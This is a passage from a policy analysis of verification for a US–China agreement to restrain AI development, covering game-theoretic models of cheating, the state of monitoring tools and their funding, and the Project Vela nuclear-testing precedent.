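Coe and Vaynman seem to contradict this. In their model, if inspection didn't make the inspected side less secure, a deal would be possible even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the victim would learn of the cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so joining would not leave it worse off. But that assumes the agreement doesn't slow the response. A government that had disbanded its research teams and stored its chips would start further behind than one that had never stopped. Letting both sides keep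 teams and equipment ready would help the victim respond faster, but it would also help the cheater arm faster.

Governments may also detect a violation and do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States took more than four years to give notice of withdrawal after accusing Russia of a violation. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations but their government acts on only half of those, p is 0.475, which is high enough if T is 5 but far too low if T is 20.

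The model's payoff of 0 for a caught cheat also holds only if the response hurts the cheat. If a caught cheat keeps a head start worth 2, a state complies only if 3 ≥ (1 − p)T + 2p. With T = 5, p must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.4. The security loss with crude tools would be about 2.7, and neither side would join.

The best answer to this problem is to threaten a response that the victim would want to carry out anyway. A threat of broad trade sanctions is hard to believe, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. A threat to resume AI development is easier to believe, since a state whose rival is cheating has little reason to hold back alone. Resuming development can take away much of the cheat's advantage, but it also restarts the race. Sabotaging the cheat's data centres would be a more severe punishment, but it carries the dangers described in the previous section.

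### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

A different objection is that inspection could make things worse even if nobody cheats. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

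If two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.5, the paper's formulas give a 25 per cent chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to 50 per cent when each knows only its own, and to about 52 per cent when each knows both. When everything is public, the leader cuts its safety just enough to keep a close rival from overtaking it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

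The increase from 50 to 52 per cent is small, and it can reverse under other assumptions. If each team minds the other's victory half as much as a disaster, and capabilities range from 0 to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 82 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 73 per cent when each knows both teams' capabilities. The chance is still lowest, at 60 per cent, when neither team knows any capability, even its own, but no inspection policy could create that situation.

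The result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, instead models a race in which luck matters. It finds that revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive.

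The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement to keep, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models restraint directly. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

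In this model, secrecy makes restraint less attractive because a firm whose internal progress stays hidden for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Learning that a rival has kept a promise to slow down makes restraint easier, even though learning that it is just behind can be dangerous while both are racing. Inspectors can often check a promise without measuring who is ahead, for example by confirming that no training run exceeded a cap. Counting chips is more troublesome because it reveals both whether a promise was kept and who is ahead. The two sides might therefore agree on limits before they exchange full inventories, so that an alarming count would not prompt either to speed up.

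### When one side is ahead

The payoffs above were the same for both sides, but the United States has about eight times as many AI chips as China by the estimates given earlier, and its models are some months ahead. A leader expects to do better in a race, so it gives up more by stopping. If racing is worth 2 to the United States and 0.5 to China, the United States would refuse the easier deal (T = 5) with crude tools, because each side would get only 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. China would accept it. With better tools, each would get 2.2 and both would accept. With T = 20, the United States would refuse even with better tools.

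Trump's argument that a leader doesn't open up to its rival therefore has some logic, but a leader also has reason to want inspection tools that reveal less. The argument is weaker if the lead is likely to shrink, because racing is then worth less. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. American officials would find that arrangement very hard to accept.

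The American stock of chips is so large that a small error in counting it could conceal a large number by Chinese standards. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to demand closer inspection than they would want to accept themselves. Weisiger makes a related point about nuclear weapons in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, arguing that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. A complete map of a few large sites is also more useful to an attacker than a map of many.

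The sides would also have to decide what an equal limit means. A limit of two million chips each would let China keep its whole stock running but require the United States to switch off seven-eighths of its own. Letting each side keep what it had would require China to accept permanent inferiority. Negotiators of the naval treaties between the world wars faced the same problem and allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but Japan abandoned the treaties in the 1930s. Limiting how fast each side may advance would avoid fixing a ratio of chips, but inspectors would find the rate of advance harder to measure than the number of chips.

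Washington could offer China something in return, such as looser export controls. If that made restraint worth 5 to China instead of 3, China could accept even the harder deal with crude tools. At the required p = 0.75, it would lose 3 in security and still come out ahead by 2. But the United States would gain nothing if the concession also reduced its own payoff by 2. Negotiators would need concessions that help the receiver more than they hurt the giver, and selling advanced chips to a rival may not qualify.

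### Gaming the agreement

If an agreement freezes each side's stock of chips at the number inspectors first count, both sides have a reason to buy as many as possible beforehand. Sales are growing so fast that the stock could more than double during a year of negotiation, even if nobody were trying to beat the deadline. Negotiators could use an earlier date as the baseline and reconstruct the count from factory and sales records. This would remove the incentive for a late rush, but each side could still gain by hiding chips from the count. Negotiators could also limit how the chips are used, so that extra ones would be less useful.

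Developers could also obey the limit and put their effort elsewhere. After the naval treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage research on better algorithms or on getting more out of finished models. None of this would be cheating, so better detection would not stop it. If this shift reduced the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, the easier deal would need p = 0.6. Even with better tools, the security loss would be 1.2, leaving each side with 0.8, and both would rather race.

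A rule that limits only computing power is less valuable than it looks, because developers can partly make up for the limit with better algorithms. The cap would still be useful. Developers already look for better algorithms, and testing them takes computing power, so a cap would slow some of that work too. Negotiators would need to choose an input that is hard to replace and review the limit often.

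Inspectors might also gather information for an attack, as Iraq feared. The locations of the largest AI data centres are mostly public already, but a visit could reveal a building's weak points. Privacy-preserving tools do little to hide these. Sensors, fixed routes and a neutral inspectorate would help more, but a neutral inspectorate can still be infiltrated, and Chinese officials are unlikely to forget that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

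### Companies that pay for their governments' promises

The state gains security from an agreement, but private companies would have to open their buildings and bear most of the cost. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, shutting down 100,000 chips for one day would lose their owner $4.8 million. A leaked training method could cost far more. Customers might also move their data to a site that foreign inspectors don't visit. A government could value an agreement at 3 while the company carrying it out lost money.

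A company might cheat without its government's knowledge. It would be doing so for profit, so the detection needed to deter it could differ from what would deter a state. Governments can fine their own companies or imprison executives much more easily than they can punish a rival power. But a government that depends on its leading AI company may prefer to protect it, and the other side would find it hard to tell whether the government was involved in the cheating.

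Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Inspection could have that effect, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, and a cap would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Exempting small companies would help them, but a cheater could then hide work among many exempt firms.

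Governments could pay for downtime and equipment, insure companies against leaks, and apply the same rules to every large developer. The equipment should be easy to pay for, since Coe and Vaynman consider monitoring costs typically negligible compared with the costs of arming or war. Compensating a company for a stolen secret would be much harder, because the company might not discover the theft for years or might be unable to prove that an inspector was responsible.

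## How mature is verification research, and how much is spent on it?

Most of the equipment two governments would need to inspect each other's AI infrastructure doesn't exist yet, though they could easily afford it. The Institute for Progress judges that no technology for checking the use of AI chips is mature, and that most of the promising ones don't yet have working prototypes.

### What exists in late 2026

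The table sorts the main methods by stage of development. An idea exists only on paper or in simulation. A laboratory demonstration has worked on real chips under researchers' control. A pilot combines the parts on a working cluster. Two governments could start using a deployable method as soon as they agreed to, although a determined cheat might still beat it.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
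|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Deployable | The host has to let inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Deployable | Staff may be too loyal or too frightened to talk |
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Deployable, and already in use | Shows buildings better than it shows computing |
| Confidential computing | Deployable between companies | A state with physical access to the chip may defeat it |
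| Rerunning logged inference | Laboratory demonstration, with a pilot under construction | Small changes can hide within the tolerance |
| Rerunning logged training | Laboratory demonstration | An operator might design code to fool a partial rerun |
| Power probes on single chips | Laboratory demonstration | Too many false alarms across a large site |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Laboratory demonstration on small models | Far too slow |
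| Network taps on outside cables | Idea, with a pilot under construction | The simulated version is much slower than a real link |
| One power meter for a whole building | Idea, tested on simulated data | A small forbidden job could escape notice |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | Idea | Both sides have to trust its maker |
| Neutral data centre | Idea | Nobody has publicly shown how to secure one |
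| AI inspector | Idea | Neither side would trust one that the other had trained |

Most of the verification methods that could be deployed now are old. Inspectors have counted weapons, sealed containers and interviewed staff for decades, and could do much the same in a data centre. But these methods reveal little about what the chips are computing, and most of the methods that would reveal it are still being developed in laboratories.

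People who build the tools describe a similar gap. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress report by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, on systems that rerun logged work. Amodo reports significant progress on the algorithms but grades several other parts "not on track", including the security of the machines that do the reruns, checks that the taps are installed correctly, and physical security. Attempts to break the reruns had not started. Both companies work in this field and gain if readers believe that much remains to be done. But their account is plausible, because researchers can test an algorithm on a few rented chips but need a building to practise securing a tap.

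How much work remains also depends on what inspectors need to know. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya is drafting a complete design for a system that rivals could use. Cankaya expects that coarse measures, such as the total operations used in training or the share of computing devoted to it, would not be enough to stop covert development or use, so the draft calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass and ties it to a particular chip and time.

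Cankaya's hardest case is a state that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A power meter could not distinguish this from ordinary customer service. Power measurements might soon be good enough for a pilot if negotiators only wanted to know that a site did no training. To control what people do with models, they would need taps, logs, reruns and somewhere safe to read the records.

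### Two pilots without results

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the tolerance test that Karvonen and colleagues developed, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The taps record the traffic, other machines rerun a sample of the logged work, and DiFR checks whether any differences between the two runs are small enough to be rounding errors. Researchers had already tested DiFR in the laboratory, but with direct access to the model's inputs and settings. In a working system, they have to match the log to traffic captured from a cable, and a lost packet could make an accurate record look false.

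The pilot could therefore measure how often honest records fail a check. Inspectors need that rate to interpret a failure, and nobody yet knows it for a complete system.

In August 2026, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the pilot was still under construction. He invited Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, to review the system and try to disguise training as inference. Amodo describes the pilot's design but gives no results. The company is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. In a memory wipe, inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for it back, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

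Lucid, an American start-up, is building a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to check where the chips are, what work they do, and which model they have loaded. The project will last 18 months. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, but Lucid describes the project as just starting.

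In Lucid's design, a small controller starts before the rest of the server, checks its built-in software for tampering and signs the power readings. The processors issue signed statements about what they are running. Network equipment restricts the traffic and records its pattern without keeping its contents. Another machine in the cluster compares all this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove one unnoticed.

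This design relies on the chips' own security features more than a treaty between rivals probably could. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone the supplier's own government, and wants a system that works even if neither side trusts the other's chips. Amodo's combination of taps and reruns comes closer to this. Lucid also plans to add reruns to its testbed.

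Lucid's arrangements for having the system attacked may prove more valuable than the system's design. The host institute directs the attackers and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before testing begins, both sides will agree on how to publish the results, and they will publish failures as well as successes. The attackers will try to replace the servers' built-in software, forge the chips' signed statements, falsify power readings, smuggle data out through the network and physically tamper with the equipment.

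The system has to meet several targets, some of them modest. Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. If the estimates for the earlier example site of 100,000 chips were all 10 per cent too low, the work of 10,000 chips could go undetected, enough to repeat GPT-4's training one and a half times in 90 days. Random errors on individual chips would largely cancel out, so the testbed needs to establish whether its errors are random or biased. Another target is to fix every serious software vulnerability that the attackers find, but meeting it would be weak evidence of security if the attackers were unskilled.

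Even strong attackers would have less time than a state, which, Cankaya points out, could practise in secret on a replica until it found an attack that worked reliably. But the state would then have to beat every layer of the real system each time it cheated, which is harder than beating one device in a laboratory. Lucid acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts are handling the number of devices on the cables and making sure that each is properly in place.

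Researchers without their own facility have few places to practise. Lucid Computing offers them free access to a single cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. Lucid's *AI infra field guide* says they can test power, network and physical monitoring there, but it does not guarantee that AI chips will be available. A researcher could learn to fit a tap to a real cable but might have no training run to monitor.

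### How long would the rest take?

Published estimates of how long verification would take to prepare range from no time to several years, mainly because they refer to different milestones. Scher and Thiergart, also of MIRI, wrote in 2024 that governments could start immediately, meaning only that they could count chips, seal cabinets and install cameras if the host cooperated.

Cankaya wants a design that governments could fully deploy in "weeks or months, not years". That means fitting monitors to existing AI chips, because waiting for chips with trustworthy monitors built in would take years. It also means using parts that suppliers can already make in quantity, and relying on guards and cameras to prevent tampering. The weeks or months would start only once the design is ready. It is not ready yet, as Cankaya still asks readers how much covert computing would matter and how two governments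 should decide whether a failed check was cheating or a fault.

The Oxford Martin group's 2025 estimate of a few years assumes that governments make a serious effort and either build and guard a neutral data centre or find another safe place to examine secrets. Baker and colleagues say success depends on progress with the open research problems. Their standard is high because they want confidence even when a capable government is trying to cheat.

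These views are compatible. The designers of the network tap think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and Lucid allows 18 months to build and attack a system with sixteen chips. Suppose a new team took six months to build a demonstration, 18 months to have outsiders attack it, and 12 more to repair and retest it. After three years it would have a well-tested small system, but it would still have to make that system work on a site thousands of times larger.

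Three years may be too long for the purpose that has drawn most attention to the field. The Institute for Progress cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Those companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, and their forecasts may be wrong. But if the forecasts are right, a team that began in December 2026 and kept to this schedule would finish its small system in late 2029, after AI research could already have been automated.

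Money could shorten parts of the schedule by letting several teams test competing designs at once and by giving teams their own servers, so they wouldn't have to wait for somebody else's. But engineers would still have to wait for an attacker to find a weakness before they could repair it, and guards from both countries would still have to watch a neutral data centre for as long as it took to build. The Institute for Progress thinks governments that wanted an agreement before the tools were ready would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

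### Fifteen engineers or fifty people?

Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on AI verification. There were fewer than a dozen projects, and at most two of the research and development projects had more than five full-time staff. The Institute for Progress gives a figure of "barely 50 people" by "some optimistic measures".

Much of the difference probably comes from who is counted. An engineer who designs taps full-time belongs in both figures. A professor who spends one day a week on cryptographic proofs for AI, or a policy researcher who works out which claims a treaty should cover, might be among the 50 people but not the 15 full-time engineers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, helped to start a workshop in Berkeley that drew about 40 people, including independent researchers and staff of companies,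 universities and think tanks, so a count of about 50 interested specialists is plausible.

The number of people working on verification depends heavily on who is counted. Lucid had a core team of about 15 in November 2026, as many people as Milton had counted worldwide in August. Counting all of them would roughly double Milton's figure, but some sell the product or run the business, and some of the engineers work for commercial customers. Lucid may also have hired people since August.

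Both figures probably leave out most of the engineers whose work the field borrows. Nvidia's engineers developed confidential computing for customers who wanted to protect their data, and cryptographers developed hashes and Merkle trees for other purposes, so verification researchers didn't have to fund any of this work. A headcount of 15 or 50 therefore understates the effort behind these components, but it may be a fair estimate of how few people are trying to combine them into a system that two hostile governments could use.

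Milton acknowledges that Amodo is "talking our own book", and a low headcount supports the argument that a government could become a leader cheaply. The Institute for Progress also wants more public spending. But someone who runs a company in such a small field probably knows most of the people in it, and even the larger figure is no more than the number of people in a classroom.

### Where the money comes from

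Milton estimated that less than £15 million (about $20 million at $1.33 to the pound) had ever been spent on technical verification research for international coordination, and that the total could be as low as £5 million to £10 million. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from industry, universities and think tanks, so £15 million works out at about £2.5 million a year.

The total is consistent with the headcount. If a full-time engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment, 15 engineers cost £3 million a year. At that rate, £5 million to £10 million would last about 20 to 40 months, and the field was smaller before that. But both estimates come from Milton, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

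Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made one of the few identifiable public grants, for *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, a University of Birmingham project running from April 2025 to September 2026. The university's project page does not list the amount. Such research could help a rival state check a model without seeing its secrets, but it could equally help a domestic regulator, so whether the grant belongs in Milton's total depends on what use the researchers intended.

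Public money also supports the European institute that hosts Lucid's testbed and directs the attackers. Its staff time and building may be worth a good deal, but a list of grants to verification companies would not include them. AISI had the skills to do more, but in August Milton urged it to start a verification team and offer grants, which suggests it was doing neither on any scale.

The Institute for Progress found no US organisation with a mandate to have verification tools ready if the government needed them soon. It wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, to help lead that work.

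AI companies have publicly offered more encouragement than money. According to Milton, Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest in verification, but Milton mentions no payment by either. OpenAI did employ Baker as a contractor for most of the research behind the 2023 study of nuclear arms control, so an AI company has paid for work in the field at least once. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter, but they asked the US government to support the work. Their employers could supply time on real AI hardware, which small research teams find hard to buy.

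Donors support part of the field through non-profits. MIRI's technical governance team, where Cankaya works, has designed complete systems, and the Berkeley workshop gave researchers a chance to divide up the work. Hardware is expensive, unlike design papers and workshops, and the largest sum recently made public comes from investors.

Lucid was raising about $13 million in November 2026, according to one of its investors, ACHETER-LOUER.FR (2026), a French property-advertising company that also buys cryptocurrency. The company invested $249,992, which it calculates would give it 0.24 per cent of Lucid if Lucid completes the round. Its announcement quotes Lucid's chief executive, Kristian Rönn, but does not say whether the rest of the money has arrived.

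That stake implies that the whole company is worth about $104 million, five times Milton's upper estimate of all spending on the field to date. The investors must be counting on more than a treaty. Lucid also offers to prove to businesses and governments where their AI work runs and whether a model is the one they tested. It has some commercial contracts and rents out computing power. The new money will pay for customer projects, sales and daily expenses as well as engineering and research, so only part of the $13 million would belong in Milton's total.

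The Institute for Progress thinks that verification between rivals is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. Lucid's fundraising is consistent with this view. A bank that wants its data kept in France needs protection from a careless or dishonest cloud company, but it doesn't usually need a device that can survive a year of attacks by the Chinese or American government. Commercial customers may pay for better location checks, model identification and network equipment, but leave governments or donors to pay for the extra security that rivals would demand.

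Lucid's spending plans also show how expensive test hardware is. An earlier plan included buying many additional AI chips, but the company has left them out of its plans for the new money. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of one advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack-scale system at more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, which could be more than the field has ever spent.

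### What the comparisons can show

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Milton's upper estimate for all spending on verification research so far is $20 million, which the four companies together would spend in about 15 minutes at that rate.

The comparison shows that the industry could easily afford far more research, but not whether more money would produce a working system or how much would be enough. The companies are buying chips and buildings that they expect to earn money from, and some of these have little to do with AI. That spending may not help a researcher find an idea sooner for a problem such as how to stop a hidden radio in a power meter.

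Spending on verification research is better compared with the cost of using verification than with the cost of AI in general. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. If half of the $725 billion went on AI hardware, 1 per cent of that half would be about $3.6 billion, or 180 times Milton's upper estimate of £15 million. The tap designers estimate that the hard disks alone for a year's records at a site with 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, which is also somewhat more than Milton's figure. The research has therefore cost very little compared with the equipment it might lead governments to buy, and finding a serious flaw before they buy it could save many times the cost of the test.

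Nuclear inspection gives a sense of what governments will pay each year to check each other. In the early 2020s, the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards was roughly €150 million a year. Milton's upper estimate would have covered about six weeks of that. The IAEA's budget is a rough guide to the cost of running inspections once an agreement exists. It is a poor guide to the cost of inventing the tools, because the IAEA runs an established inspectorate with laboratories, cameras and staff around the world, while AI researchers are still trying to find out which instruments work. National laboratories and other government programmes also pay for much of the development of nuclear safeguards technology outside this budget.

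## Should much more be spent on verification research, and on what?

Verification research has cost so little that one government could multiply the field's entire budget without much strain. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Tools that a rival power can't defeat take years to build and test.
2. Leaders' interest in a deal may last only months.
3. No company or country gains enough from the tools to pay for them alone.
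4. Leaders who want a deal but lack precise tools must choose between a crude limit and no limit.

If all four claims are true, somebody has to pay for the verification tools before anyone knows whether leaders will want them. The Institute for Progress and Milton together make most of this argument.

### Are the premises true?

In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist, a co-author of the Institute for Progress's proposals, says that designers have to settle a chip's design about a year before production starts, and that the new chips then need at least another year to make up most of the world's AI computing power. Built-in monitoring features would therefore take at least two years to matter, even if their design were finished today. In the same interview, Janet Egan of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, says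 that hardening devices against tampering by a sophisticated state would take well over a year.

Fist thinks governments could have a passable system within 12 months by combining the security features of existing chips with human inspections, but calls it "extremely brittle". So the premise that verification tools take years to develop holds for tools that must withstand an attack by a state, but not for tools that only need to catch careless cheating.

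The history of nuclear testing gives some support to the idea that political openings are short. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both softened their positions on banning all nuclear tests, but by July 1963 they had settled for a partial ban. Negotiators didn't agree the text of a full ban until 1996, and that treaty had still not entered into force when Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna wrote *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The two powers had been negotiating since 1958, though, so one could equally say the opening lasted five years.

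Preparing early is also harder for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Underground explosions shake the ground in much the same way as they did decades ago, but a monitor designed for the chips of 2026 may not work with those of 2029. A government that wanted tools ready whenever an agreement became possible would have to keep paying to update them.

A single funder can sometimes gain enough from verification research to pay for it alone. The United States paid for most of its nuclear monitoring research itself, because it wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty. A large AI company could also pay for the whole field, and Fist points out that the leading developers have massive budgets. The bigger obstacle is that each potential funder would benefit if another funded the work first, which Milton calls a bystander effect.

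The partial test ban of 1963 shows what can happen when leaders settle for a crude limit. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where American officials doubted that they could tell explosions from earthquakes. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the treaty did not hold back the superpowers' weapons development. A limit on AI that covered only what inspectors could easily see might likewise move the work elsewhere. But the treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, so a crude limit can still be worth having.

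### Project Vela

The Institute for Progress wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, to run a verification programme modelled on DARPA's earlier Project Vela. The institute describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban treaty, but Vela began four years before the treaty, and much of its work concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not ban.

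When the test-ban talks opened in 1958, scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva that summer and recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, so inspectors would need to visit only the rest. Because of further tests in Nevada that October, the Americans told the Soviets in January 1959 that the network would be that reliable only down to about 20 kilotons.

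An American panel led by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, the study of earthquakes and other vibrations in the ground. The field had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Department of Defense started the programme on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

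By January 1961, the part of Vela that covered underground tests was spending at a rate of $66 million a year. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) called it the country's largest earth-science effort. That rate can't have lasted, because the National Research Council puts all Vela spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. American consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since the mid-1960s, so this is about $2 billion today. Between 1970 and 1987 the agency spent another $262 million on seismic research, worth roughly $1.4 billion today. Neither total includes Vela's satellites. Milton's upper estimate for all AI verification research so far is about $20 million, around one-hundredth of Vela's pre-1970 seismology spending after inflation.

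The money produced results within a few years. Researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against background noise. They also found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above the size then thought to match a 20-kiloton explosion, rather than the 100 they had assumed. Records from a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations helped geologists establish that the continents move. The first satellites went into orbit six days after the 1963 treaty took effect, according to *VELA*, an account of the satellite programme. Twelve satellites watched for explosions over 21 years, and their detectors also gave rise to gamma-ray astronomy, according to Sandia Lab News.

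### Did the tools lead to agreements?

The wish for a nuclear test ban led to the research on verifying one, at least at first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating about ten months before the Vela program existed. Tony Tether, a former director of DARPA, told Defense Media Network that the United States joined the 1963 test ban treaty only because of the Vela satellites. The prospect of satellites may have reassured some senators, but none was in orbit when the treaty was signed or took effect.

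The research produced better data, which helped bring the two sides closer. In early 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In August 1962 the Americans reported that they would fail to identify only 10 to 15 of the larger Soviet events each year. By the end of the year they were asking for 8 to 10 inspections, while the Soviet Union still offered two or three. The gap had shrunk from 17 inspections to about six. The Cuban missile crisis had also contributed by making both governments more flexible.

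Better tools did not settle the remaining disagreement over a full nuclear test ban. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva. A full ban was still almost thirty years away. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American side had also considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons, and instruments outside the testing country could easily have monitored any of the three. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude that Washington probably chose the highest limit because it interfered least with American weapons.

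Fist cites another case, an X-ray scanner that measured missiles as they left a Soviet factory under the INF Treaty, and credits it with making the treaty possible. But the scanner began operating in 1990, more than two years after Reagan and Gorbachev signed. The negotiators needed to believe that such a device would work, but they were willing to sign before they had it. In both cases, research helped leaders who already wanted a deal by showing them how little intrusion they could settle for.

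Research can also make a deal harder to reach. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter showed that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. The same year, Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, scientists knew the true number was about zero.

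Romney's estimate rested on very few explosions. Today's judgements about AI monitoring rest on similarly few trials and could prove just as wrong, whether too optimistic or too pessimistic. A small research programme might therefore be the most dangerous kind for an agreement, because it could end after researchers have found ways to cheat but before they have found ways to counter them.

### A break-even example

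The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what the case for more spending depends on. Suppose that a $300 million programme would raise the chance of having good tools in time from 20 to 50 per cent, that there is a 5 per cent chance that leaders want a deal in time, and that a deal is impossible without the tools. The programme then raises the chance of a deal by

(0.50 − 0.20) × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

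It pays off if the deal is worth more than $300 million ÷ 0.015 = $20 billion.

That is about ten days of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. A deal would also be worth $20 billion if it cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. But that value must be net of whatever the world loses by slowing AI down, such as later medical treatments. Someone who thinks the delay would do more harm than the deal would prevent should not fund the programme at all.

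The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Rise in the chance of a deal (percentage points) | Value the deal must have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | $20 billion |
| The chance that leaders want a deal is only 0.5% | 0.15 | $200 billion |
| Skilled people are scarce, so the money raises the chance of tools only to 25% | 0.25 | $120 billion |
| Companies would have raised the chance of tools to 40% anyway | 0.5 | $60 billion |
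| The programme raises leaders' interest from 5% to 6% | 2.0 | $15 billion |
| The programme reveals ways to cheat, and leaders' interest falls from 5% to 3% | 0.5 | $60 billion |

The programme is a much worse investment if politics is the real obstacle. A deal would have to be worth ten times as much for the programme to break even if the chance that leaders want one is 0.5 per cent rather than 5 per cent. And if news of ways to cheat reduced the chance that leaders want a deal from 5 to 2 per cent, the programme would achieve nothing, because half of 2 per cent is 1 per cent, the same chance of a deal as without the programme.

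The case for more research also depends on how well crude tools work. If leaders could get three-quarters of a deal's benefit with chip counts and inspections, better tools would add only the last quarter, and the full deal would have to be worth $80 billion to justify the research spending.

The calculation also treats the $300 million as a single purchase, but the first part of the money would probably achieve more than the last. If the first $50 million raised the chance of having verification tools from 20 to 35 per cent, it would be worth spending for a deal worth at least about $7 billion. If the other $250 million added the remaining 15 points, the deal would need to be worth about $33 billion to justify it. This favours spending in stages, with each stage depending on the findings of the one before. A funder who doubts that a deal is politically likely could still reasonably pay for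 the first stage.

### Could governments manage with what they have?

Data centres are harder to monitor from outside than nuclear tests. An explosion sends out a signal that nobody can switch off, but a data centre gives off mostly heat, which looks the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Vela therefore gives only some support to the view that intelligence agencies and existing hardware are enough. Its satellites and many of its stations monitored Soviet tests from outside, and the 1963 treaty did not mention verification.

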